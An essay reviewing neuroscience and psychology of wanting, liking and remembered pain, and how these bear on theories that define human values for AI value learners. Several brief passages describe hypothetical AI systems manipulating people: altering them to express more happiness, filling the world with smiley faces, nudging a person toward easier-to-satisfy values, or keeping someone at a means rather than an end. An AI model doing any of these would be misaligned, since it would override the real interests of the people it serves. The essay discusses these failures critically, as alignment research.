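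The injured rats' facial reactions also changed with experience, so they were more than fixed reflexes. The researchers gave eight of these rats a new sweet solution, followed each time by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After three pairings, the rats reacted to the taste with disgust, as the controls did.

With so few animals, the absence of a difference is weak evidence that dopamine has no effect on liking at all. But a large loss of pleasure should have been visible, and the eight rats with the worst damage to the neostriatum made more pleasure reactions than the controls. A more serious worry is that a rat without dopamine may have trouble reaching the food bowl, so its failure to eat is weaker evidence of what it wants. Experiments that raise dopamine avoid this problem. In their 2016 review, *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*,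 Berridge and Robinson describe one in which electrical stimulation of the dopamine system made rats eat four times as much without increasing their pleasure reactions.

Human studies support the same conclusion, with the advantage that people can report how they feel. In some studies, drugs that suppress dopamine reduced people's desire for more cocaine or amphetamine, but not the pleasure they reported from those stimulants. About 15% of Parkinson's patients who take certain dopamine-stimulating medicines develop compulsions to gamble, shop or pursue a hobby to excess. The compulsions usually fade soon after the patient stops the medicine, and according to the review, patients have almost never described them as intensely pleasurable.

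Pleasure seems to depend on much smaller areas of the brain. One of these "hotspots" in the rat's nucleus accumbens takes up about a cubic millimetre, or a tenth of the structure. Opioids there increase pleasure reactions to sugar, but dopamine doesn't.

### Wanting something that was never pleasant

Even if wanting isn't the same as pleasure, an animal might want things because it remembers enjoying them. Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience* using salt, which rats find disgusting at high concentrations unless they are short of sodium. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so most have never been short of it.

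*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which rats learned that one tone came before sugar, another came before a solution three times as salty as seawater, and a third came before neither. The experimenters recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, an area through which the reward circuits send their output. At first only the sugar tone produced much firing. The experimenters then used drugs to bring on a salt shortage overnight and played the tones again without giving any salt. The neurons now fired at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone.

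The rats' behaviour changed just as quickly. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) slid a metal lever into the cage before each infusion of salt. Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The first time the lever appeared after the salt shortage began, they went straight to it, sniffed it and gnawed on it, although they had only ever found the taste of the salt disgusting.

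The rats enjoyed the salt, although the subtitle of Tindell and colleagues' paper, which refers to wanting what was never liked, could suggest that they wouldn't. When the experimenters gave them salt later that day, they made about 40 times as many pleasure reactions to it as on any earlier day. More than 80% had made such reactions to the lever even before tasting the salt. The experiment therefore shows that wanting can change before an animal has had any pleasure to remember, but it doesn't show that the rats wanted something they didn't like.

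Zhang and colleagues model the change by adding a term for the body's current state to the value the animal has learned:

current pull = learned value + log κ.

When the state is the same as in training, κ is 1 and the added term, ln κ, is zero. Suppose the rat has learned a value of −1.3 for the salt lever, and the shortage raises κ to 5. The added term is then about 1.6, so the pull becomes −1.3 + 1.6 = 0.3, and the rat approaches. Multiplying −1.3 by 5 would instead give −6.5, a stronger aversion. The researchers use a multiplying version for cases where an attraction grows or shrinks without changing sign.

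It isn't clear how far the result extends beyond salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons also respond to the taste of salt according to the rat's sodium level, but its authors know of no other food that can switch from punishment to reward in this way. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a LessWrong post, contrasts the salt studies with an experiment in which rats did have to learn from experience what would satisfy them. Thirsty rats that had drunk sugar water only when hungry did not favour the lever that delivered it until they had found out, by drinking it, that it quenches thirst.

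Even so, the salt studies show the risk of inferring what an animal wants from what it has done. Until the day of the test, these rats had always avoided the lever, so a reward function fitted to their past behavior would predict that they would keep avoiding it.

### Addiction

Berridge and Robinson built a theory of addiction on the distinction between wanting and liking. Repeated heavy use of a drug can make the dopamine system react more strongly, and perhaps permanently, to anything the person associates with the drug. The pleasure of taking it doesn't have to increase, and may even fall. The person then feels a powerful urge to take the drug on seeing a syringe or an old drinking companion, even years later and without expecting to enjoy it much.

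They distinguish this kind of wanting from an ordinary, considered desire for a goal, which may explain the conflict in Frankfurt's unwilling addict. On this theory, relapse is also a poor guide to what he prefers on the whole. Suppose he is tempted 300 times in a year and resists 99% of the time. The chance that he resists every time is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so about 95% of people like him would relapse at least once.

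Zhang and colleagues tested part of the theory on rats that had learned a fixed sequence of two cues followed by sugar. Some of the rats received binge-like doses of amphetamine and then went a month without it. Their neurons responded more strongly to the second cue, which drew the most approach behaviour. Their response to the sugar itself did not grow in the same way, although it should have if the drug had mainly made sugar more enjoyable.

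In humans the evidence is more mixed. Some brain-imaging studies find that addicted people release less dopamine than others when they take a drug, and some researchers conclude that addiction is mainly a shortage of dopamine. Berridge and Robinson reply that the same people often react more strongly to drug cues, and that a hospital scanner is very different from the places where they normally take drugs. This reply is reasonable, though Berridge and Robinson are defending their own theory. They also have to explain why only about 30% of people who take cocaine become addicted in the long term, which they attribute to differences in genes, hormones, stress and patterns of use.

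### Liking as a first estimate

The computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan argues in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022) that pleasure is a quick guess about what something will turn out to be worth. This is nearly the opposite of the view that addiction might suggest, in which liking measures a thing's true worth and wanting is the part that goes wrong.

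His main example is food. An animal needs nutrients, but digestion takes time. By the time the gut registers a meal, the animal has done many other things, so it is hard to learn which action provided the nutrients. A sweet taste is immediate and usually predicts calories, so it can stand in for the nutrients until the gut registers them.

Dayan expresses this with a standard rule from reinforcement learning. The animal learns from the prediction error, the difference between what it expected and what it got:

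error = r + V(next) − V(now).

Here r is the reward at this moment, and V is the learned forecast of future reward. Dayan adds a term φ for the hint that pleasure gives:

error = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now).

Suppose φ rises from 0 to 1 when the rat tastes something sweet and returns to 0 at digestion. If the food is sugar, a reward of 1 arrives as φ falls, and the two cancel. If it is a calorie-free sweetener, no reward arrives to offset the fall, which leaves an error of −1. Over the whole episode, φ adds 1 and then subtracts 1, so it speeds up learning without changing what the rat eventually learns to expect. This is why Dayan calls the draft editable.

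In his simulation, food appears on 30% of trials and its benefit comes several steps later, so the correct value of the starting point is 0.3. The simulated animal's estimate reaches this value far sooner with the hint than without it. If the hint fades before digestion, the estimate rises quickly, dips and then recovers.

These simulations show that the idea could work, not that rat brains work this way. Dayan does cite experiments that separate taste from nutrition by letting an animal lick one liquid while a pump puts another into its stomach. He takes them to show that what the gut detects matters more than taste in overeating. On his account, nutrition should determine the outcome when the two conflict.

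We have some idea of what the long-run worth of food consists of, but it's much harder to say what it would be for a friendship or a letter to a brother. Dayan's account would lead us to treat the pleasantness of a chatbot's reply as a guess about its long-run worth, to be checked later, but someone would still have to decide what to check it against.

### Choosing more pain

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew a related distinction between decision utility, which is the weight an outcome has in a person's choice, and experienced utility, which is how good or bad the outcome feels as it happens. As Berridge and Aldridge note, he and his colleagues also distinguished predicted utility, how good a person expects the outcome to feel, from remembered utility, how good it seems afterward. Zhang and colleagues identify the wanting in their experiments with decision utility, which can rise while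 the other three stay the same.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 people to hold a hand in cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15°C. Most people still found the warmer water painful, though less so. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long trial when asked which they would rather repeat.

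The usual explanation is the peak-end rule, according to which people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last moment, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Suppose a man rates his pain at 8 out of 10 for the first minute, and it then falls steadily to 4 over the extra half-minute of the long trial. His ratings, added up second by second, total 480 for the short trial and 660 for the long one. But the average of the peak and the end is 8 for the short trial and 6 for the long one, so if he chooses by memory, he will choose the long trial.

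Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) looked for the same pattern in hospitals. They asked 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having kidney stones broken up to rate their pain every minute during the procedure and to judge the total pain afterwards. The judgements depended strongly on the worst pain and on the pain in the last three minutes. The colonoscopies lasted from a few minutes to more than an hour, yet patients did not remember the long ones as especially bad.

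These patients made no choices, but a later randomized trial by Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) came closer to testing choice. For about half of the 682 patients, the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than the earlier part of the procedure. These patients rated the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant than the other patients did (4.4 against 4.9 out of 10) and were somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy in later years. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule* examines the ethics of doing this deliberately.

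The basic finding has held up well. A meta-analysis by Alaybek and colleagues (2022) found a strong correlation between peak-end scores and people's later evaluations, and almost no effect of duration. But the plain average of people's ratings predicted their evaluations about as well as the peak-end score. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a demanding mental task, the peak, the end and the average each helped predict what participants remembered, but the total did not.

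The rule also has limits. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that the effect weakens between three and seven weeks after the event, as people rely more on general knowledge of what such events are like. The time-weighted average of people's feelings best predicts how they judge a whole day, and they largely ignore how the day ended. So people may not judge a marriage or a career the way they judge a minute and a half of cold water.

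A preferentist can say that the 22 people misremembered and would have chosen the short trial if they had seen a graph of their own pain. Some probably would have. But a person may have a reason to care about the memory, since the pain is over in 90 seconds and the memory can last for years. For the colonoscopy patients, a better memory seems to have made a useful check-up easier to face.

### Predicting one's own feelings

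Preferentists blame the gap between choice and later feeling on ignorance, so it matters how well people can foresee what they will feel. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked assistant professors to predict how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure, a permanent post. They expected the outcome to make a large difference, but former colleagues who had already been through the decision reported a much smaller one. The researchers argue that people overlook how good they are at explaining away disappointments. However, the study compared different groups of people, and those who had been denied tenure might have differed from the forecasters in other ways.

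A second cause is that people think about the event and forget what else will be going on. In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) asked college football fans how they would feel in the days after a game. Those who first wrote down what else they would be doing made more moderate predictions.

Gilbert and Ebert (2002) connected such errors to choice. Photography students could keep one of two prints they had made. Some had to decide for good, while others could swap the print within the next few days. The students who couldn't swap ended up liking their print more. Other students did not foresee this, and most preferred to have the option of swapping, though it would leave them less satisfied. Still, someone might want the freedom to change their mind for its own sake, even knowing they would like their print less.

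*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) challenged the standard method for testing how well people predict their feelings. Researchers typically ask people how they will feel if, say, their candidate loses an election, and then ask after the election how they feel in general. Most people take the first question to mean how they will feel when they think about the result. When Levine and colleagues asked about feelings towards the event both times, people predicted the intensity of their feelings accurately. They overestimated it mainly when the second question didn't mention the event.

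Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied that the challenge left out many studies that had found the bias, and that asking people directly about the event can make their feelings seem stronger. Later work supports a middle position. Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) studied 643 students awaiting an exam grade and 706 Americans around the 2016 presidential election. People were better at predicting how intense their emotion about the event would be than how often they would feel it or how it would affect their mood.

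This is fairly good news for anyone trying to learn about emotional value by asking people. How a man would feel about losing his brother, rather than his average mood months later, shows what his brother means to him. People seem reasonably good at predicting such feelings, which weakens the preferentist's appeal to ignorance.

### Whether choice needs feeling

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that people can't choose well without feelings. In an experiment by Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), players drew cards from four decks for play money. Two decks paid $100 a card but carried such large fines that players lost $250 overall for every ten cards. The other two paid $50 a card but had smaller fines, so players gained $250 for every ten cards. Healthy people gradually moved to the $50 decks. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead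 that helps connect emotion with decisions, kept returning to the $100 decks, although their intelligence was normal.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) then measured how much ten healthy people and six such patients sweated before each draw. The healthy players began to sweat when they were about to draw from a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks, before they could say what was wrong with them. The patients showed no such reaction. Three of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. Damasio's explanation is that bodily signals of emotion, which he calls somatic markers, steer people away from bad options before they have finished reasoning about the choice.

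Maia and McClelland (2004) doubted that the players knew so little. The original experimenters had asked only broad questions, such as what the players knew about the game. With more detailed questions, Maia and McClelland found that players who chose well could usually say which decks were better, often before their choices showed it. So healthy players may have been acting on conscious knowledge, and that knowledge could have caused the sweating.

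Their criticism doesn't explain the three patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose badly, but Fellows and Farah (2005) offer a possible explanation. In the original game, the bad decks start with a run of wins, so players have to unlearn a first impression. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards to remove those early wins, patients with the same kind of damage did as well as healthy people. The patients' difficulty may have been in changing course rather than in feeling. Healthy players are also less consistent than the early studies suggested. Steingroever and colleagues (2013) found that many of them favour decks with rare losses, even when those decks lose money overall.

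The gambling task therefore gives Damasio's idea only limited support. If some form of the idea is right, emotions already help cause people's choices, and a reward model trained on those choices will pick up some of the emotions' influence. But the model could not distinguish a player who avoids a bad deck out of fear from one who has calculated that the deck loses money.

### Pleasure and caring

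Most of these experiments measure affect, such as the pleasantness of sugar, the pain of cold water or the satisfaction of owning a photograph, rather than emotional value. A father who sits up all night in a hospital with his sick daughter is miserable minute by minute, but he stays because he is afraid for her and would feel guilty if he left. A system that aimed to maximize his experienced utility would send him to the cinema, where he would have a better time. The forecasting studies come closest to capturing why he stays, since they measure how people feel about an event, but they cover events like grades and elections, which matter far less to people than a daughter's illness.

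We also can't determine by measurement which of two conflicting quantities to serve. A doctor trying to minimize pain as it happens would give the short trial to the 22 people who chose the long one, while a doctor trying to respect their choice would give them the long one. The doctors could agree on every rating and every choice in the experiment and still disagree about which trial to give. To settle that disagreement, they would need a view about what makes someone's life go well.

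## Theories that define human values by feeling or by the brain's reward

Several researchers have proposed that an AI should learn something that underlies people's preferences, such as the feelings attached to their ideas or the signals their brains learn from. If one of these proposals works, a developer could predict what people would choose in situations nobody has faced before and tell which choices matter to them.

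### Ideas with feelings attached

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, asks what a "value learner" should look for. A value learner is a hypothetical AI that first learns human values and then acts on them. Sotala defines a preference as a function that takes the state of a person and of the world and returns the person's decision between options. Economists find this definition useful because it lets them predict behaviour without knowing anyone's reasons. Sotala gives four reasons it isn't enough for a value learner.

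His first reason is inner conflict. Besides Frankfurt's addict, he cites a test called Less Is More, in which a child points at a tray of two treats or a tray of five and gets the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five, although they understand the rule. If we inferred their preferences from these choices, we would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

Sotala also objects that this kind of preference leaves out experience, so we can't distinguish what people both want and like from what they only want. It doesn't explain how values change or how people extend them to new circumstances. American law, for example, once gave landowners control of everything above their land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes were invented, that rule would have exposed every transcontinental flight to countless trespass suits. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme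 Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed reasonable because owners lost little and it made air travel possible. A system that had recorded the old preference without the reasons for it could not have worked out that the change was reasonable.

These objections are stronger against choice data than against preference in Hausman's inclusive sense. Hausman could say that the child prefers five treats but fails to act on the preference. The aeroplane case is harder for him to answer, because even a perfect record of what landowners preferred in 1850 would probably include no preferences about aeroplanes.

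Sotala's alternative starts from evolution. Animals can't observe how many descendants their actions will eventually produce, so evolution has favoured brains that reward things that led to descendants in the past, such as eating. To learn from these rewards, an animal has to recognize when two situations lead to similar things, and Sotala thinks animals use concepts to do this. He points to an AI system that learned to play Atari games. In its internal representation of Space Invaders, screens that looked different but had similar expected future rewards were close together.

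If concepts group situations by reward, the brain could attach a forecast of reward to each concept. Sotala suggests that it stores at least part of this forecast as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with an idea. On this view, human values are concepts that "abstract over situations in which we've previously received rewards" and that people have come to value for their own sake. For instance, a man's warm feeling at the thought of his brother would summarize the rewards of years of jokes and shared meals.

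Feelings change with circumstances, as a forecast of reward should. Someone walking alone at night may be frightened by a familiar route that they found pleasant in the afternoon. Feelings also spread to whatever comes before a reward or punishment, as a forecast should. People who fear snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then grow anxious about any occasion where someone might suggest one. A reinforcement learning system passes value back to earlier states in much the same way.

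Sotala brings in emotions through appraisal theories, according to which an emotion results from evaluating an event. For example, judging that something is lost forever may cause sadness. Sadness can make people passive, which is appropriate if they cannot get the thing back. Very different events can cause the same emotion, so Sotala thinks emotions help the brain recognize which situations are alike. In a simulation by Marinier and Laird (2008), a learning system with simple emotions learned faster than a standard one because its emotions gave it frequent feedback on its progress, while the standard system got feedback only at the goal.

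The evidence that feelings about ideas guide behaviour is mostly correlational. In one study, high-school students' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. In another, Americans' feelings about nuclear power predicted their support for it, even after controlling for their worldview. These results fit Sotala's theory, but they would also fit a theory in which people first decide, for example, to support nuclear power and then come to like it.

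### From feelings to decisions

Sotala's value learner would first find a person's sources of reward, including food, pain, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map the person's concepts and the feeling attached to each, and use this map to rank possible outcomes. If it was unsure about an outcome, it would simulate the person living in those circumstances and estimate how they would come to value them. The system would therefore derive preferences from feelings.

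Such a system could make people easier to please by changing their values. Sotala proposes that it judge its actions by the person's present values and rule out any action that conflicts with them. But he also suggests that there may be no single correct way to resolve conflicts among a person's values. In that case, the system might nudge the person towards whichever values are easiest to fulfil, as long as their existing values allow it. This condition may not protect people well. A lonely man would be easier to satisfy if he cared less about his brother, and he may have no settled view about whether a chatbot should nudge him that way.

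A mathematical result points to another problem with using the brain's forecasts. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers people who judge situations by their value function, and a learning algorithm that treats those judgements as reward. A value function forecasts future reward, so it gives credit to means as well as ends. Suppose a man gets a reward of 10 from visiting his brother and none from waiting at the station, but the station has a value of 9 because the train leads to the visit. Assume that no reward after the visit counts. If a system adds up these values hour by hour, an hour at the station followed by an hour's visit totals 19, while six hours at the station total 54, so the system keeps him at the station.

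In their example, Marklund and colleagues prove that the system that does best by the learned reward does very badly by the real one, and that even slight confusion of means with ends can cause this. Sotala's theory does separate the two, because instrumental values lose their appeal once they stop leading to the original reward, while intrinsic values keep it. But a system can't tell the two apart by a person's present feelings, since someone can feel just as warmly about money as about music. It would have to work out how the person would feel about money that bought nothing. Marklund and colleagues say future systems might learn to separate means from ends, but they think doing so perfectly may be too difficult.

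Sotala focuses on liking, a choice he calls a preliminary conjecture. He knows from the rat experiments that wanting can occur separately from liking, so feelings of liking may not include all of the brain's forecast. He sets wanting aside because values that involve liking seem closer to what people enjoy, while wanting without liking seems closer to compulsion.

The father who sits up all night with his sick daughter seems to be a counterexample, because he enjoys none of it and isn't acting under a compulsion. Sotala can answer that the father's feelings about the night are unpleasant but his feelings about his daughter are not. This is a good answer, and it is possible because the theory attaches affect to concepts instead of moments. However, "liking" now means something quite different from a rat's pleasure at sugar, so the rat experiments support the theory less.

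Sotala also admits that his framework is not specific enough to make new predictions. For example, it would not have predicted, as a rival theory correctly did, that less emotional people tend to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. It can describe an addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling attached to the idea of being a drug user, but it doesn't fully explain why he takes the drug anyway. This gap is serious because inner conflict was Sotala's first objection to defining values as preferences.

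### Three rewards for one person

Another proposal deals with inner conflict by treating liking, wanting and approving as separate types of preference, each with its own reward function. A camera would record people's facial expressions to measure liking. Inverse reinforcement learning would estimate wanting from their behaviour. For approval, people would rate situations with a number. The argument for keeping the three apart is that one can find an example of every combination:

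| Liking | Wanting | Approving | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Experiencing love |
| Yes | Yes | No | Eating chocolate |
| Yes | No | Yes | Many hobbies, which people enjoy and approve of but rarely get round to |
| Yes | No | No | Eating foie gras |
| No | Yes | Yes | Running, just before the runner's high |
| No | Yes | No | Taking a drug that an addict no longer enjoys |
| No | No | Yes | Working |
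| No | No | No | Torture |

The table makes it plausible that none of the three determines the others. Some of its examples are debatable, since plenty of people like their work, but one person who fits each row is enough. The three can still influence one another, as when people enjoy an activity more because they approve of it.

Wanting is hard to measure separately from liking and approval. People often choose things because they like or approve of them, so their behaviour doesn't measure wanting alone. In 2001, Hibbard proposed rewarding AI for happiness that it recognized in people's faces, voices and body language, as he recalls in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He later acknowledged that such a system might alter people to make them express more happiness.

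The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a better-known version of this worry. In Heylighen's (2026) retelling in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a system that measured happiness by counting smiles could fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard and others have replied that a system that confused smileys with happiness would not be very intelligent. But a system could understand happiness and still make smileys if its designers had rewarded it for making them.

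Using three measures reduces this risk somewhat. If a man smiles constantly but his behaviour and his ratings suggest he is miserable, the system can treat the conflict as a sign that a measurement is wrong, and ask him. This check may be the most useful part of the proposal, and it doesn't require a formula for combining the measures.

To choose an action when the three conflict, however, the system does need a formula. The proposal's example is Bob, who is on a diet and has a sweet tooth. Suppose he has the following scores out of 10, which are invented for illustration:

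| Outcome | Liking | Wanting | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob sees sugar and eats it | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Bob sees sugar and resists | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Bob never sees sugar | 5 | 4 | 7 |

A system that follows what Bob wants will give him the sugar. One that follows what he approves of will put the sugar in front of him and help him resist, since he is proudest of himself when he does. A cautious system might pick the outcome whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are 2 for eating, 1 for resisting and 4 for never seeing the sugar, so it will hide the sugar. Another option in the proposal is to square each score's distance from the maximum and choose the outcome with the smallest total. The totals are 66 (1 + 1 + 64) for eating, 146 for resisting and 70 for never seeing the sugar, so Bob eats. If his approval of eating falls from 2 to 1, the total for eating rises to 83 and the system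 hides the sugar.

The choice also depends on how the three scores are scaled. If the system adds them as they are, Bob eats, with 20 points against 12 and 16. If it counts approval double, the totals become 22, 21 and 23, and the system hides the sugar. We can't work out from Bob's face or behaviour how many points of approval a smile is worth.

One suggestion in the proposal is to ask people how they would like the system to combine their scores. Their approval would then decide the formula, and many people might accept that. Another suggestion is to choose the formula using people's satisfaction in hindsight. But judgments made in hindsight can also be flawed. The colonoscopy patients, for example, largely ignored how long their procedures had lasted.

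None of the three measures captures emotional value directly. A camera in the hospital would record the father's fear as dislike and count it against staying, even though he is afraid because he loves his daughter. His approval would probably count in favour of staying, but so would that of a man who stayed only out of duty.

### The brain's own reward function

An AI could also aim at the reward from which people's brains learn, rather than at their feelings about particular things. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), Butlin assesses this idea by asking whether a life that scored highly on this target would be good for the person living it.

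Butlin defines a person's reward function as their innate disposition to treat stimuli as having value for the purpose of learning. In most people it would give positive values to food, sex and some social interactions, and negative ones to injury and illness. *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* gives a similar list, with eating when hungry as positive, pain and suffocation as negative, and a group of social instincts. Butlin leaves out ice cream, books, sports and specific friendships because people have to learn to value them. He calls the reward function a person's most fundamental values in the sense that they learn their other values from it, and might have learned different ones in different circumstances.

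Butlin sees some reason to think that a life high in this reward would be good. It would include plenty of food and little physical suffering, as well as good relationships if people need real friends and relatives to get large social rewards. It would be most likely to lack knowledge, achievement and excellence, but it might include even these, since some researchers think the brain rewards progress in learning.

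Simulations by Singh and colleagues (2009), which Sotala describes, suggest why evolution might have favoured this. The simulated animals could do nothing useful for their survival in the first half of their lives. They did best when their reward function made them spend that time practising simple skills they would need later.

Even so, a high-reward life could lack something very important. A man may find the company of people like his brother rewarding, but his reward function doesn't include his brother in particular. A system that aimed only at reward could replace the brother with someone who was equally good company. This is close to the mistake of treating Anderson's dog like a hammer.

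Butlin himself gives three reasons for doubt. One is that an animal's brain has to produce its own reward signals from what the animal perceives, whereas in standard reinforcement learning the reward reaches the learner from outside. It might therefore be possible to produce a high-reward life by stimulating the brain directly. *Shard theory is it true for humans* recounts a famous case in which rats with electrodes in a certain part of the brain pressed a lever for more stimulation until they were exhausted, and ignored food even when they were starving. The pressing doesn't show that they enjoyed the stimulation, since there is evidence that wanting can occur without liking.

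Another doubt concerns how reward relates to pleasure. If they are the same, any very pleasant life has high reward, including one spent in the experience machine that the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974. The machine gives people whatever experiences they would like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank with electrodes on their brains. Many philosophers think such a life would not be good. But if pleasure is only a signal of reward, or only one kind of reward, a life in the machine might not have high reward, so the objection depends on a question that psychologists haven't settled.

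Finally, people may not have a reward function. Many researchers think the brain has several systems for learning values, and these may use different rewards. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how people learn and choose.

A hedonist can reply that people are reluctant to enter Nozick's machine because they are attached to their present lives or don't trust the machine to work. This may explain some of the reluctance. But suppose a mother in the tank constantly and vividly experiences talking to her son, and her son dies outside it. Her experience doesn't change, though what she cared about was her son. If a thing's emotional value is how people would feel about what happens to it, we have to look at what happens to it as well as how they feel now.

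*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) proposes using the brain's rewards more selectively. Researchers would infer them from behaviour, brain structure and neural recordings, put the relevant ones into AI systems, and discard those that lead to aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy. This seems sensible, but the researchers would need some other standard to decide which rewards to keep. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss a related challenge. If evolution gave people their values because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, the fact that people have those values may be little reason to think them correct. The challenge matters more if an AI is supposed to do what is right than if it is only supposed to serve what people care about.

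### Feeling as evidence of value

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2024 that felt reward is evidence about what people value rather than the thing they value. *Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between the state an agent pursues, such as eating an ice cream, and the signal the agent uses to score the result.

Suppose a man isn't sure whether he misses his brother or only hates having lost an argument, and gives each possibility a 50% chance. His brother telephones, and he feels a rush of joy. If he would feel this with probability 0.8 when he misses his brother and 0.2 when he doesn't, the chance that he misses him is now

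(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Now suppose he had just taken a drug that makes 95% of telephone calls joyful, whoever is calling. The joy is equally likely either way, so the chance stays at 50%. The feeling may be just as strong, but he learns nothing about his brother from it. This explains why someone can sensibly refuse the experience machine while using joy and grief to learn what matters to them. It also gives an AI a reason not to produce the feelings directly, because they would then stop being informative.

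The difficulty is explaining where the 0.8 and the 0.2 come from. The man needs some idea of how joy relates to what he values before he can learn anything from his joy. Perhaps people start out trusting their feelings, as they trust their eyes, and learn through experience when to discount them. This seems right for drugs and bad moods. It helps less with the woman who feels guilty about divorce, because she has to decide whether her guilt is evidence that she values her marriage or is left over from her upbringing.

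*Values, Valence, and Alignment* discusses a similar view from the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who holds that valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling, represents value. On his account, a creature in pain can perceive something as bad without having the concept of badness, much as an animal can see roughly how many dots are on a screen without having a concept of number. The essay rejects this account because it explains valence in terms of value, which is more complicated. It proposes instead that the brain constructs values by combining many valence signals, and that people prefer whichever outcome has the higher total.

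If this is correct, there may be no separate fact about the man's values for his joy to reveal. But the essay's model has trouble with the drugged telephone call, because the drug raises the valence and so, other things being equal, should make the call more valuable. The essay also says that the model depends on neuroscience that nobody has done yet and describes a person's values only at a single time. Wentworth and Lorell's view better describes how people reason about their feelings, but it does not explain what makes a conclusion about one's own values true.

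### Values as learned influences

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, also denies that reward is what people value, and treats it as a cause of their values. As CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* summarizes it, values are influences on decisions, or "shards", that form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. Suppose a woman tells a joke and her friend smiles. The smile activates her brain's reward centre, and her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. After enough such occasions, she develops a friendship shard that inclines her to seek the friend's company when the friend is nearby.

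Several shards may be active at once and incline a person toward different plans. Someone can therefore be generous at home and ruthless at work without having one consistent ranking of outcomes. The theory also explains why the woman might refuse to enter the experience machine. She would evaluate entering it with the shards she already has, and her friendship shard would weigh against leaving her friend behind. The extra reward from the machine wouldn't change this, because the shard formed around her friend rather than the reward signal.

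*Shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with research on learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, in which people and animals learn to respond to whatever has accompanied a reward. In a 2016 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, participants searched for circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. They became quicker to notice the colours that had earned money, and the effect was stronger in those who released more dopamine.

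But conditioning is only one kind of learning. People also pursue goals they have thought about, and they pick up many of their long-term aims by imitating or listening to others. A man who has never had a heart attack can give up butter because his doctor told him to. The essay argues that shard theory neglects these conscious influences, though it grants that conditioned habits often override them.

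It also raises a biological objection: a dog that had the same experiences as a child would end up with very different values, so the structure of the brain must matter as well as the history of rewards. Twin studies support this by suggesting that even political attitudes are partly heritable. A defender can answer that genes may influence how a brain learns without specifying what it will value. This answer is plausible for political attitudes, but reinforcement alone can't explain why the rats in the salt experiments suddenly approached a lever they had always avoided.

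Shard theory also uses the word "value" very broadly. If any learned influence on decisions is a value, an unwilling addict's craving is one of his values just as much as his love for his children is. The theory may explain well how people come to be moved by so many different things, but we would need to add Watson's distinction between wanting and valuing to identify which of those things a person endorses.

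### What an AI would do for someone in grief

Suppose a woman's sister died a month ago. Every evening the woman asks a chatbot to go through her sister's old letters with her, and she cries each time. The chatbot's reasons to continue or stop depend on the theory.

A system that rewarded itself for pleasant facial expressions would put the letters away and suggest a comedy. It might also suggest a painkiller, since Carruthers cites evidence that paracetamol (Tylenol) can blunt grief as well as physical pain, though the drug seems to blunt pleasure too. A system that went by what she wants would continue with the letters, because she asks for them every night. A system that went by approval would have to ask whether she thinks the evenings are good for her. A system that combined all three would face the same problem as with Bob, and its choice could depend on how much weight its designers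 gave to tears.

If the system aimed at Butlin's reward function, it would encourage the woman to spend more time with other people. This is reasonable advice for someone who is lonely. But it treats her sister as a source of company, and the woman is crying because she has lost her sister in particular.

Sotala's value learner would represent the situation more accurately. Its map would show that the woman associates her sister with deep affection, even though the letters are painful to read. It would treat her sadness as a response to a permanent loss, and would not treat her passivity as a fault to correct. It would also leave her attachment alone unless her own values favoured weakening it. On Wentworth and Lorell's view, her grief is evidence of how much her sister mattered, and a pill could remove some of that evidence without reducing the loss. The chatbot might help her work out what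 she misses most, and she might decide to call her sister's children.

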